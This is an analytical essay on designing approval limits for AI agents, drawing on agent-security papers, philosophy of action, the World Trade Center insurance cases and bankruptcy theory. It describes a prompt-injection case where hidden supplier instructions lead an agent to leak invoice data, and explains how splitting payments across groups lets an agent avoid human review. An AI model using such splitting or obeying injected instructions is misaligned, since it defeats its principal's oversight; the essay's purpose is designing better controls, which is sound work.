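# What Counts as One Action When an AI Agent Has an Approval Limit

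## What an approval limit counts

An approval limit is a rule that an AI agent must get a person's consent before it does anything above a set size. The size is usually a sum of money, but it could also be a number of files, emails or customer accounts. Companies have long set such limits for their staff. A manager may approve purchases up to some amount, and anything larger needs approval from someone more senior. Software can apply a limit more consistently because it checks every time, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one action. If an agent makes ten purchases for one project, a $5,000 limit could apply to each purchase or to their total.

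Researchers have not agreed on what an agent is. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied real use of agents in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The study's working definition of an agent is an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. A *tool call* is a single request from the agent to one of these tools, such as one payment or one file deletion. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for and whose approval it needs.

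A *grant* is the authority the principal gives the agent for a task, with its conditions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the grant from an approval, which is a person's explicit yes to one sensitive operation or to widening the grant. It also distinguishes what an agent is allowed to do from what its tools make possible. An agent that holds the company's card number can spend up to the card's limit, even if its grant allows less. *Escalation* means stopping to ask the principal or a reviewer for approval, and the approval limit determines when the agent must do this.

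An approval limit needs a *unit* and a *grouping rule* as well as a figure. The unit is whatever the limit treats as one action and measures as a whole. The grouping rule decides which tool calls to add together before comparing the total with the figure. Let v(b) be the size of a call b, and let G(a) be the group containing call a and every earlier call that the rule puts with it. The agent escalates at a when the sum of v(b) over all the calls in G(a) exceeds the figure L. If the rule never puts two calls together, G(a) contains only a, and L applies to each call separately. Treating each call separately is also a grouping rule, though it is easy to adopt without noticing that there was a choice.

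### Why one call is often too small a unit

What the principal cares about may not be visible in any single call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

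Hossain and colleagues also measured how this affects the person who decides. Eighty volunteers each approved or refused twelve requests. Half of the requests were harmful, and two thirds of those were harmful only in light of earlier steps. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next step approved 55% of the harmful requests. Those who saw the exact details of the call, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%, and took more than twice as long (a median of 38.6 seconds against 16.3). Volunteers whose screen stated the combined consequence of the steps in one place approved 24.2%, though the difference from the plain log could be chance. With twenty volunteers per screen and no preregistration, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but it is plausible that people approve more harmful requests when they see only the next step.

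Researchers who study agents must also choose what to count as one action. Anthropic sampled nearly a million individual tool calls from its customers' traffic because it could not reliably tell which calls belonged to the same piece of work. The company acknowledges that, as a result, the sample cannot show how actions combine into longer sequences.

Projects come in parts, with separate suppliers and invoices. An agent that pays each invoice as it arrives will spend a large sum in small amounts, even if nobody planned it or gave the agent hidden instructions. *Splitting* means doing something large as several smaller acts, each within the limit, whether on purpose or not.

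### Where current products ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026. Fifteen pause the agent mid-run to ask a person for approval, though they do so at different levels. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders or networks the agent can reach, and fourteen accept written rules. The more mature products combine all three.

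| Level of the request | Examples that Wang and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Each command | Claude Code, Manus, Copilot CLI, Cursor, Windsurf |
| Each tool call | LangChain, ChatGPT Actions |
| A plan or checkpoint | Devin |
| A whole session | Session-wide permissions in Copilot CLI; "always allow" in Claude Code |
| The edge of a sandbox | Codex |

The first two levels are similar, but a request per command covers the exact line the agent wants to run, while a request per tool call covers the tool in general, such as the one that sends mail. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code change. Codex, another coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and interrupts the user only when an operation would reach outside it.

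Wang and colleagues find that single commands and calls are the most common levels, but they name products at each level without counting them. They relied on public documentation, so they may have missed controls that a product's maker does not describe.

Claude Code is in the table twice because the user can change what one approval covers. By default, the user must approve each action. A user who tires of this can click "always allow", which approves every later instance of the same action. The click changes the unit from one command to an open-ended class of commands, and nobody decides how much that class may add up to. None of the levels in the table is a running total. Someone who approves payments one by one can keep a total in their head, but approving each call doesn't require it.

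Asking for approval at every call can also mean asking too often. Zhou and Zhang point out that several tool calls may carry out a single decision that the user has already approved, and that a new call within the scope of that decision needs no new approval. Suppose a director approves a move to new servers at a cost of up to $9,000. The agent may need a dozen calls to rent the machines, copy the data and pay the invoices, and asking at each one would put the same question to the director a dozen times. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions hold, and grouping related operations into one clearly bounded request. They reasonably list this among the field's open problems, since somebody still has to say where the decision begins and ends.

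### A ceiling on the total

The most explicit proposal for adding calls up comes from finance. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) sets out two ceilings for agents that deal with customers, such as those that issue refunds or change credit limits. The first applies to single actions. Each action a has a size v(a), measured in money or, for actions such as suspending an account, on a severity scale that the institution draws up. The agent may act alone only if v(a) ≤ κ, where κ is that agent's ceiling. A human must approve anything larger. The ceiling applies however confident the agent is, because a confident agent can still be wrong.

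Aldridge and Krawciw then argue that a ceiling on each action is not enough. To use invented figures, an agent with a ceiling of $100 per refund could issue a hundred refunds of $90 and pay out $9,000 without asking anybody. So they add a second ceiling, K, on the sum of v(a) over everything the agent does in a rolling window of length Δ. An agent that crosses K loses its power to act alone until a review has taken place, which is harsher than the result of crossing the first ceiling, where only the large refund is sent to a person.

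The second ceiling is a grouping rule whose group contains every action in the window, related or not. Aldridge and Krawciw leave the length of the window and the height of both ceilings to each institution, but say the team that builds the agent should not set them alone. They have not tested the scheme. They support the ceiling on single actions with incidents in which a firm had to honour what its chatbot had told a customer. They support the ceiling on the total by analogy with an investment fund whose limits on single positions, by their account, did not protect it from its total exposure. The case for some second ceiling hardly depends on the analogy, because κ does not limit how many times the agent may act and so cannot bound the total.

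Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) give a similar warning about payments between agents. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), they survey designs that let agents pay one another over blockchains. They conclude that authorization rules constrain individual transactions but do not capture cumulative spending, so a run of valid payments can exceed what the owner intended through repetition, fragmentation or timing. They also criticize Mastercard Agent Pay, a scheme that lets agents pay by card, because it authorizes each interaction independently, which is poorly suited to tasks with many small payments.

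The warning is stronger than Zhang and colleagues' own catalogue of designs supports. The catalogue includes programmable wallets whose rules can include rate limits and caps on cumulative spending, so some designers have already built limits on totals. The wallet's owner still has to specify which payments count toward the total and, where several agents share one limit, whose payments count.

### The six payments

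Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, with an approval limit of $5,000. In one week, the agent makes six payments.

| Payment | Time | Amount | Supplier | What it buys | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Monday 09:00 | $2,400 | A | Server capacity for a data migration | Engineering |
| P2 | Monday 15:00 | $2,300 | A | Staff training for the migration | Engineering |
| P3 | Tuesday 10:00 | $1,900 | B | Data transfer for the migration | Engineering |
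| P4 | Tuesday 11:00 | $1,200 | C | Catering for an unrelated meeting | Engineering |
| P5 | Wednesday 14:00 | $2,800 | A | Support renewal for finance software | Finance |
| P6 | Friday 10:00 | $1,600 | D | Removal of the old hardware, part of the migration | Operations |

Four of these payments (P1, P2, P3 and P6) belong to the migration, which costs $8,200 in all. The principal would want to be asked about the migration, but not about the catering (P4) or the support renewal (P5), which are unrelated to it and together cost well under $5,000.

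Under the formula above, the agent asks for approval of every payment that puts or keeps its group's total above $5,000. An approval does not reset the total to zero. If a group contained exactly the four migration payments, its total would be $4,700 after P2, $6,600 after P3 and $8,200 after P6. The agent would ask at P3 on Tuesday morning, after making half of the project's payments, and again at P6 on Friday.

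If the limit applies to each payment separately, the agent never asks for approval, because even the largest of the six, P5, is $2,800, which is $2,200 below the limit. The company spends $8,200 on a migration that the principal wanted to hear about. These payments form a *gap*, a set of acts that the principal would want to be asked about but that the grouping rule never adds together.

Lowering the limit does not fix the rule, because the amounts of single payments do not distinguish the migration from the rest. To stop one of the migration payments, the limit would have to drop below $2,400, and any limit that low also stops P5, which is larger than all of them. To stop all four, it would have to drop below $1,600, and then at least five of the week's six payments need approval. Even then, the principal sees separate requests for $2,800 or less, and none shows the $8,200 total.

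The alternative is to keep the limit at $5,000 and add payments together. This risks *over-escalation*, which is asking for approval because the rule has added unrelated acts together, such as counting the catering towards the migration. Which calls are added together depends on the *grouping key*, the feature that the calls in a group share. There are five candidates. Grouping by time adds up whatever the agent does within some period, such as one day or any seven days in a row. Grouping by purpose adds up calls that serve the same task or project, in this case the migration. Grouping by counterparty adds up payments to the same person or firm, so P1, P2 and P5 form a group because all three go to supplier A. Grouping by resource adds up calls that draw on the same account, budget, file or machine, so P1 to P4 form a group because all four draw on the engineering budget. Grouping by effect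 adds up calls that contribute to one change in the world, whatever their project name, payee or account.

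## What it means to count one action

The five grouping keys give different totals for the same week of payments. If there were a plain fact about how many actions an agent had performed, a company could apply the limit to each action and would not have to choose a key. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about how to count a person's actions, and some of their examples resemble the payment case.

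### One act under many descriptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells an example from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man is moving his arms up and down to operate a pump. He is operating the pump to pump water, and he is pumping the water, which is poisoned, to poison the people in the house. Anscombe held that this is one action with several true descriptions.

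Donald Davidson also counted it as one action when a person flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The person makes a single movement, which is intentional under the descriptions "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar".

For an AI agent, issuing a tool call is a fair equivalent of moving a body. At 09:00 on Monday, the agent in the six-payments example sends an instruction to the company's bank. Davidson would count this as one action, even though by sending the instruction the agent pays supplier A, buys server capacity, takes $2,400 out of the engineering budget and begins the migration.

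In 1965 Joel Feinberg coined the term *accordion effect* for how such descriptions stretch. Because people can describe an action by what it causes, a description can cover only the bare movement or include distant results. This makes the size of an action uncertain, as well as the number of actions. P1 is a payment of $2,400, but if the new servers are useless until the company finishes the migration, the agent may in effect have committed the company to $8,200. But committing the company to later payments is different from making them. The agent did not pay for the staff training by paying for the servers, so no description of P1, however wide, includes P2.

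Alvin Goldman counted very differently in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He defined an act as a person's exemplifying a property at a particular time. Flipping the switch, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are three properties and therefore three acts, even though the person moved only once. P1 alone then contains many acts, among them paying supplier A, spending $2,400 and drawing on the engineering budget. A limit that added up the sizes of these three acts would count the same $2,400 three times. A company could accept Goldman's theory and avoid this by adding up only the most basic act in each set, but that rule would be the company's own and not part of the theory.

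Paprzycka (2010) places Judith Jarvis Thomson and Carl Ginet between these extremes. On their view, a larger act has smaller events as its parts, so turning on the light consists of flipping the switch together with the light's coming on. This helps with acts whose results arrive late. John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln on 14 April 1865, and Lincoln died the next day. If the killing were just the shooting, Booth would have finished killing Lincoln while Lincoln was still alive. On Thomson and Ginet's view, the death is part of the killing, so the killing lasted until the next day. Payments can raise the same difficulty. When an agent sends an instruction on Friday and the bank completes the transfer on Monday, a company that adds up payments by the week has to decide which week this one belongs to.

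### Two payments, two events

The underlying question in these disagreements is when two descriptions refer to the same event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) sets out the main answers. In 1969 Davidson proposed that events are identical if and only if they have the same causes and the same effects. For example, a metal ball can rotate and heat up at the same time and in the same place, but the rotation and the heating have different causes and effects, so Davidson could count them as two events. Critics replied that the test is circular because causes and effects are themselves events, so nobody can apply it without already knowing which events are the same.

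Davidson gave up the test in 1985. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he joined W. V. O. Quine in identifying events by their location in space and time. The drawback is that the ball's rotation and its heating now seem to be one event.

Jaegwon Kim, whose view is close to Goldman's, held that events are the same only if they have the same subject, property and time. This means there are a great many events. Dying and dying violently are different properties, so Kim could count Caesar's death and Caesar's violent death as two events. The encyclopedia article *Event Theory* reports an objection from Lawrence Lombard and Jonathan Bennett that Kim's account of events is more plausible as an account of facts.

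| Test | What one event must share | Result for P1 and P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's, until 1985 | Causes and effects | Two events, since P1 secured servers and P2 secured training |
| Quine's, and later Davidson's | Place and time | Two events, six hours apart |
| Kim's | Subject, property and time | Two events, six hours apart |

The tests give different results for the Caesar and metal ball examples, but nobody in the debate would count fewer than two acts in payments P1 and P2. Goldman would count more than two, and Thomson and Ginet would find no reason to treat either payment as part of the other.

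This doesn't help the company much. Accountants add up distinct payments every day, so the fact that P1 and P2 are distinct doesn't determine whether to count them together. Identity matters mainly for avoiding double counting. Suppose the agent sends P1, hears nothing from the bank and sends it again, and the bank discards the second message as a duplicate. The agent has made two tool calls but only one transfer, so a running total of $4,800 would be wrong.

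### Acts as parts of acts

The company needs to know when several acts make up a larger one. Michael Thompson's *Life and Action* (2008) is more useful here because it starts from actions still in progress. Someone who makes an omelet checks the ingredients, buys milk, melts the butter and breaks the eggs. Thompson treats these as phases of one unfolding action, and he thinks the breaks an observer might draw between intending, preparing and doing are largely arbitrary. He also argues that the most basic reason a person can give for acting is something larger that they are doing. For example, the man at the pump is moving his arms because he is pumping water.

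We can group the six payments by asking the same question. The agent bought server capacity because it was moving the company's data to new servers, and it made P2, P3 and P6 for the same reason. P4, the catering payment, had a different reason, even though the agent made it only an hour after P3, while the migration was still under way. The three-day gap between P3 and P6 does not split the migration into two actions. Kevin Falvey observed that a person can be writing a letter, in a broad sense, even while taking a break from it.

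Some philosophers, including Gideon Yaffe and Sarah Paul, think that Thompson's approach understates the difference between intending and doing. An approval limit gives their objection some support. Before P1, the migration was only a plan, and the principal could have stopped it at no cost. By Tuesday, the company had spent $4,700 on it.

Thompson's account also leaves open how large the whole action is, because one purpose can serve a wider one. The man at the pump hopes the poisoning will bring world peace, and a migration may be part of a larger plan to cut costs.

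Some of an agent's work also has no natural end. Philosophers since Gilbert Ryle and Zeno Vendler have distinguished accomplishments, such as climbing a mountain, which can be completed, from activities, such as walking uphill, which have no built-in end and are the same throughout. The migration is an accomplishment, so a company can total its cost from start to finish. Keeping the finance software supported, which P5 pays for, is an activity. If the company renews the support every year, nothing in the activity itself marks where one total should stop and the next begin.

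Gottlob Frege made a more general point about counting in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). Someone who is handed a pile of playing cards and asked for the number cannot answer without knowing whether to count cards or complete packs. Frege concluded that a number belongs to a concept, such as "card in this pile", and not to the pile itself. The agent's week contains six payments, four suppliers, three budgets and one migration, and each of these counts is correct. The question "How many actions?" has no answer until somebody specifies the kind of thing to count. The word "action" does not specify one, because a part of an action is often an action too, and so is the larger whole to which it belongs.

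### One occurrence or two

Insurers and their customers have argued over this kind of question. In July 2001, Silverstein Properties leased the World Trade Center and arranged property insurance with about two dozen insurers, who together would pay at most $3.54 billion "per occurrence". On September 11, hijackers flew two airliners into the two towers, sixteen minutes apart, and destroyed both. Everyone agreed that the loss far exceeded $3.54 billion. Silverstein could recover up to about $3.5 billion if the attacks counted as one occurrence, and up to about $7 billion if they counted as two.

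Only one of the insurers had issued a final policy. The others had issued binders, which are short interim contracts, and these did not define "occurrence". So the courts had to find out which fuller wording each insurer had accepted.

Many insurers had received a draft from Willis, the leaseholder's broker. The draft treated all losses from one cause, or from "one series of similar causes", as a single occurrence and required the parties to add them together regardless of the time or area over which they happened. This is a grouping rule in the sense of the previous section, with cause as its key. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), Judge John M. Walker, Jr., concluded for the federal appeals court that two crashes under a single coordinated plan were at least a series of similar causes. Three insurers that had accepted the broker's draft had therefore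 insured one occurrence as a matter of law, so a jury did not need to decide the question.

Travelers, another insurer, had insisted on its own form, which used "occurrence" without defining it. Silverstein argued that New York law already gave the word a settled meaning and that the attacks were plainly two occurrences. Walker rejected this argument because the undefined word was ambiguous, so a jury would have to decide what the parties had meant by it.

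*SR International Business Insurance v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC* (Walker, 2006) describes the two-phase trial that followed. In the first phase, the jury found that nine of twelve insurance companies and all twenty Lloyd's syndicates taking part had accepted the broker's draft, so for them there was one occurrence. The second phase dealt with nine insurers that had not accepted it, and in December 2004 the jury found two occurrences for all nine. *World Trade Center leaseholder wins jury verdict in insurance battle* (JURIST, 2004) reported that this entitled Silverstein to twice as much money from their policies.

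The jury in the second phase had heard that separate aircraft had started separate fires in separate buildings. An expert had testified that insurers customarily tie an occurrence to a physical cause of loss. Most of the nine insurers' forms also had "hours clauses", which add up the losses from certain perils, such as hurricanes, within a set period. These clauses did not specifically mention fire, aircraft or terrorism.

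The appeals court upheld both verdicts in 2006, so the attacks were legally "a single event for some insurers and two events for others" (Claims Journal, 2006). Walker accepted that a jury could reasonably have interpreted the undefined word differently and found one continuous, planned event.

According to a press report republished by the law firm Proskauer, the nine insurers had provided $1.1 billion of the cover. Paying that part twice would bring the total to about $4.65 billion, close to the $4.68 billion that Claims Journal (2007) gives as the most the courts would have allowed. In May 2007 seven insurers agreed to pay $2 billion to settle all the outstanding claims. The insurers had already paid about $2.55 billion, according to JURIST's *World Trade Center insurance settlement reached* (2007), so the total was roughly $4.55 billion. The court in *World Trade Center Properties, L.L.C.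 et al v. United Airlines, Inc.*, a later suit against the airlines, put the plaintiffs' insurance recovery at $4.091 billion. The lower figure may reflect who was claiming, since the leaseholder had agreed to share insurance money with the Port Authority, which owned the site.

The broker had drafted its wide definition to help the leaseholder. A customer pays a deductible, the first part of a loss, once for each occurrence, so counting related losses as one occurrence means fewer deductibles. But when the loss exceeds the limit, the same definition has what Walker called a "perverse effect" and hurts the customer, because it allows only one recovery.

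Approval limits can go wrong in a similar way. Under the formula in the previous section, a wide group only makes the agent ask more often. But if the company also decides that one approval covers everything in the group, approval at P3 would cover P6, which the principal would not see, and a further migration invoice for $50,000. A company may therefore want a wide group for deciding when the agent must ask and a much narrower one for deciding what an approval permits.

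### How much is a matter of choice

The courts did not need a theory of events to decide the World Trade Center case. The judges applied the broker's definition where the parties had adopted it, and thought that only one answer was possible. Where the parties had left the word undefined, the jury had to decide what they had intended. This is consistent with Bennett's view of event identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on events, he held that such questions are largely about what people's words refer to, which depends heavily on context, so a metaphysical theory cannot settle them alone.

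The same division applies to an approval limit. Someone has to choose the kind of thing to count, and a company could not learn from studying its payments that it had to count by migration rather than by supplier. Once it has chosen "all payments for the migration", whether P6 belongs in the total is a question of fact, and the agent can get it wrong.

Some ways of counting actions are much better than others, so choosing one is partly a matter of discovery. A company could add up payments with odd invoice numbers, but nobody has a reason to care about that total. The principal in the example cared about the migration before anyone wrote a rule, so a rule that doesn't fully cover it is worse.

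Maher (2011), in *Action Individuation*, offers a theory that could support this objection. He argues that an action is distinguished from others by its normative role, meaning what licenses it and what it licenses in turn. If a director has approved the migration, a single permission licenses P1, P2, P3 and P6. One could extend Maher's idea and treat the four payments as a unit for that reason. The company would then use the terms of the permission to decide which payments to count together.

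That works when the permission is specific, but a company relies on its approval limit most when the permission is broad. If the agent is told only to pay the company's suppliers, one permission covers all six payments, and its wording gives no reason to separate the catering from the migration.

The principal's concerns are a better guide than the grant, but they may support more than one unit. A company worried about depending too much on supplier A would add P1, P2 and P5, which come to $7,500. A company worried about overspending in engineering would add P1 to P4, which come to $7,800. Both totals would be correct. Such concerns rule out many units, but the principal still has to say which concern the limit is meant to address.

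## Why a grouping rule misses some cases or catches too many

Suppose the principal has said that the limit is meant to control how much each project costs. The company still needs a rule that software can apply to each payment in turn, and that rule may not group payments the way the principal intended. A stronger claim is that this mismatch is inevitable, because every grouping rule either leaves a gap or causes over-escalation. The argument for this claim has four premises.

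1. If each group may reach the limit L, an agent can spend a total of X without a request by spreading it over at least X/L groups.
2. If neither splitting nor merging payments changes the burden of review, that burden must be proportional to size. A yes-or-no limit is not proportional, so it rewards splitting.
3. A rule that groups acts because they are close to each other will either separate some acts that are close or join some that are far apart.
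4. The only rule that leaves no gap, whatever the principal cares about, is a single total for everything, and that total mixes unrelated acts.

The premises hold up well, but the conclusion needs two further conditions.

### Spreading a total over several groups

The agent asks only when a group's total exceeds L, so n groups can hold up to nL without a request. A total of X therefore fits if n ≥ X/L. With fewer groups, at least one must go over the limit, and the agent has to ask. For the $8,200 migration and a $5,000 limit, X/L is 1.64, so two groups are enough. P1 and P2 come to $4,700, and P3 and P6 come to $3,500. The most that an agent can spend without asking is nL, so a company cannot work out that maximum from L alone.

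This assumes that the agent can divide the total as it likes. Three $3,000 invoices total $9,000, which is 1.8 times the $5,000 limit, so two groups would be enough if the agent could split an invoice. But no two whole invoices fit in one group, so the agent would need three groups. Fixed invoice sizes make it harder to stay under the limit, unless the supplier is willing to divide an invoice.

The number of groups, n, depends on the grouping key. Grouping by day adds a group every 24 hours, whatever the agent does. Grouping by supplier adds one only if another supplier exists and accepts the order, and grouping by account may require somebody's signature for each new account. When the limit applies to each call separately, n is the number of calls, a weakness that Aldridge and Krawciw's second ceiling addresses.

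### Why a yes-or-no limit rewards splitting

Let f(x) be the review burden of a payment of size x, such as the minutes a person spends checking it. Suppose the company wants this burden to rise with size and to stay the same however anyone splits or merges payments. Then, for any two amounts,

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y).

Setting y = x gives f(2x) = 2f(x), and adding more payments of x gives f(nx) = nf(x) for any whole number n. If all amounts are in whole cents, this completes the proof, because a payment of n cents has n times the burden of one cent.

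For a fractional amount p/q, q payments of p/q add up to p, so q·f(p/q) = f(p) = p·f(1), and therefore f(p/q) = (p/q)·f(1). Every remaining number lies between fractions that are as close to it as we like. Because f rises with size, its value at that number lies between its values at those fractions. So f(x) = cx, where c = f(1) is the burden of one unit.

Under an approval limit, a payment up to the limit needs no request, and a payment above it needs one, however large it is. An agent can therefore avoid requests by splitting payments. With a $5,000 limit, a payment of $6,000 needs one request, but two payments of $3,000 need none. Merging payments can also reduce the number of requests. Two payments of $6,000 need two requests, while a single payment of $12,000 needs only one. Merging is less of a worry for the principal, who still sees the full $12,000.

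A company that worries only about splitting can use a weaker condition, which is that splitting a payment never reduces the approval burden f, so f(x + y) ≤ f(x) + f(y). Many functions satisfy this, including one that requires one request for every payment of any size. But a function that exempts small payments cannot satisfy it unless it exempts all payments. If f is zero for every payment up to some positive limit L, any larger payment can be split into payments of L or less, so the condition requires its burden to be zero too. Graded limits, such as a manager's approval above $5,000 and a director's above $50,000, fail the condition for the same reason.

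An agent can still avoid review by splitting payments when a company groups them, because the company applies the same review rule to each group's total. Splitting a payment within a group doesn't reduce review, but splitting it across groups can. If review were proportional to size, splitting would never reduce it, but the agent could then make no payment, however small, without some review.

### Splitting and merging debts

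Economists have studied a similar problem in bankruptcy. When a firm owes more than it owns, the rule for dividing its assets among creditors may give them a reason to split or merge their claims. A bank could transfer part of its claim to its subsidiaries, or a married couple could present themselves as one creditor.

de Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, gives an example using the Talmudic rule. When there is less than half of the total debt to divide, this rule gives every creditor the same amount, except that nobody receives more than half of their claim. Suppose four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400, and there is 400 to divide. They receive 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor splits its claim into two claims of 200, each receives 87.5, so the creditor gets 175 instead of 125.

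With 700 to divide, a different part of the rule applies, and creditors gain by merging instead. The two smallest creditors would receive about 167 in total if they claimed separately, but 200 if they claimed as one. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) reports the same switch for a whole family of related rules, at a point that depends on the rule.

Only proportional division, which pays every creditor the same fraction of their claim, never rewards either tactic. O'Neill (1982) proved this in *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* under some extra conditions, including equal awards for equal claims and a weak form of continuity. De Frutos showed that these two conditions are unnecessary if no award is negative. The proof resembles the derivation above. It divides all the claims into equal pieces, shows that equal pieces must receive equal awards, and bounds the remaining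 cases between fractions.

*Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005; journal version 2007) shows that if merging and splitting claims never change the total award, awards must be additive in the claims, and a mild bound on the awards then makes them proportional. It is enough to consider merging two claims or splitting one claim in two. For claims that are positive rational numbers, Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) obtain the proportional rule from a weaker condition, which rules out gains from merging and splitting only among identical claimants. The corresponding condition for approval limits is f(nx) = nf(x), so a company that wanted review to be unaffected by division into equal instalments would already need proportional review.

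The difficulty may not come from using a fixed dollar figure. Many familiar bankruptcy rules depend only on the relative sizes of the claims, but Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, studies rules that can depend on absolute size. He finds that the proportional rule is still the only one in the class he characterises that resists both merging and splitting. The proof ideas came from AI models, and Schlegel verified the results.

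The bankruptcy results apply directly to a company with a fixed number of review hours. If it has eight hours to divide among the day's payments, the payments are the claims and the hours are the awards. The time spent on each payment may then depend on what else arrives that day, which the function f did not allow. Even so, only proportional division ensures that splitting or merging payments doesn't change their total review time.

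If the company cares about only one of the two, the direction reverses. A creditor wants a larger award, but an agent trying to avoid checks wants less review. A rule that discourages creditors from splitting a claim may therefore encourage the agent to split an action.

Ju and colleagues also note that if awards must be whole numbers, proportional division is ruled out and no rule meets the conditions. Approval requests also come in whole numbers. If a payment of one cent needs no request, then under the equation for f no payment ever needs one. If it needs one request, a payment of $50 needs 5,000. So no system that counts whole requests can give the same total when payments are split or merged and still be useful.

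### Acts that are close to each other

Some grouping rules link acts that are close in some respect, rather than sorting them into fixed categories such as days or suppliers. Suppose a rule links any two payments made within 24 hours of each other. P1 and P2 are six hours apart, P2 and P3 are 19 hours apart, and P3 and P4 are one hour apart. P1 and P3 are 25 hours apart, so the rule doesn't link them directly, but it links both to P2.

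This happens because payment A can be close to B, and B to C, without A being close to C. A rule that sorts payments into separate groups therefore cannot always keep close payments together and distant ones apart. In a chain where each payment is close to the next but the ends are far apart, keeping every close pair together puts the two ends in the same group.

If the company keeps the chain, P1 to P4 form one group of $7,800. The agent asks for approval at P3, when the total reaches $6,600, as the principal wants, but it also asks at P4, which pays for unrelated catering. If the company cuts the chain by ending each group 24 hours after its first payment, P1 and P2 form a group of $4,700, and P3 and P4 form a group of $3,100. The agent then asks about neither group, even though P2 and P3 are only 19 hours apart.

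Overlapping groups remove the need to choose where one group ends and the next begins. For each new payment, the agent could add up its payments over the previous 24 hours. At P3 the total would be only $4,200, because P1 would have left the 24-hour window an hour earlier. At P4 it would be $5,400. The agent would therefore ask for approval only for the catering that week, so the rule would miss payments that needed approval and catch one that didn't.

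Changing the 24-hour link changes which payments form a chain but does not solve the problem. With a 48-hour link, all six payments form one group of $12,200. A busy agent makes longer chains, and if it never pauses for a full day, the 24-hour chain never ends.

Grouping by resemblance raises the same problem. Training for the migration resembles other staff training, which resembles a training day with lunch, which resembles catering for a meeting, so the rule could group the migration training with the catering. Grouping by an exact label, such as a supplier number, avoids this because every payment in the group has the same label. Rules based on closeness or resemblance have the problem only when the acts form chains, so a closeness rule still works for payments that come in well-separated bursts.

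### One total for everything

A company can close gaps by making its groups larger, but closing every gap would require a single group, with one total for everything the agent does. Whenever a rule puts two acts in different groups, such as two payments of $3,000, it leaves a gap for any principal who cares about them together.

Suppose the agent makes 40 routine purchases of $150 a day. The first 33 total $4,950, and the 34th would bring the total to $5,100, so the agent asks for approval. Because an approval does not reset the total, the agent asks again before each of the six remaining purchases. The principal did not want to be asked about any of these seven. If the total carries over to the next day, the agent asks about every purchase from then on.

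The company could reset the total each day, but purchases on different days would then fall into separate groups. An agent could spend $4,950 a day for 20 working days, or $99,000 in all, without asking for approval. The company could instead keep the daily total and raise the limit to $11,000, above the level of routine spending. The agent would still ask if it paid for the whole $8,200 migration on an ordinary day, with $6,000 of routine purchases. On a quiet day with ten routine purchases, the total would reach only $9,700, and the agent would not ask.

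### An exact minimum in one payment problem

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how well any rule can do in one kind of payment problem. An agent must make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving the agent unsupervised, the payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and a rule that at most one recipient may change. This gives five approved plans, the original and four with one change each.

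The payer's business later selects one of the five plans, but the payments fall due before the service that carries them out can verify that choice. An attacker who controls the agent can use this interval to mix payments from different plans. Checking payments one at a time does not help, because each has a valid signature. Zheng and colleagues measure the damage as the total of payments made outside the selected plan.

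Suppose the selected plan changes the recipient of the 12-unit payment. A cap on the total amount sent to alternative recipients could limit the damage, but it has to be at least 12 for this approved plan to finish. A cap of 12 also allows all three payments of 4 to go to alternative recipients. The attacker can send those three payments to alternative recipients and the 12 units to the original recipient, who should no longer get them, so all 24 units go to the wrong people.

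The company could instead allow at most one payment to an alternative recipient. The attacker can still send the 12 units to the original recipient but can redirect only one payment of 4, so the worst total is now 16.

No rule that lets every approved plan finish can guarantee that fewer than 16 units go to the wrong people. The attacker can submit the complete plan that changes the recipient of one 4-unit payment, which sends 12 units and 4 units to the wrong people. The payment service receives the same requests as it would if that plan were the selected one, so the rule must let the plan finish in both cases. Random decisions don't help, because a rule that is certain to complete every approved plan is also certain to complete this attack.

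The count cap achieves the minimum. The selected plan has at most one change, so at most one payment to an original recipient can be wrong. The cap also allows at most one wrong payment to an alternative recipient. The largest possible total of wrong payments is therefore 12 + 4 = 16. More generally, if a plan may have up to q changes and changing a recipient does not change the amount, the minimum is the sum of the 2q largest payments, or of all the payments if there are fewer than 2q.

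The proof assumes that the attacker can submit any approved plan in the available time and with the same funds, and that nothing reveals which plan is the right one. It also assumes that every approved plan must finish without further approval, and that the payer and the payment service are trustworthy. A trusted message identifying the selected plan before the payments fall due would reduce the wrong total to zero. If only some payments can wait for the message, the minimum depends on the ones that cannot. The figure of 24 for the amount cap also assumes that the attacker has time to make a mix of payments that no approved plan contains.

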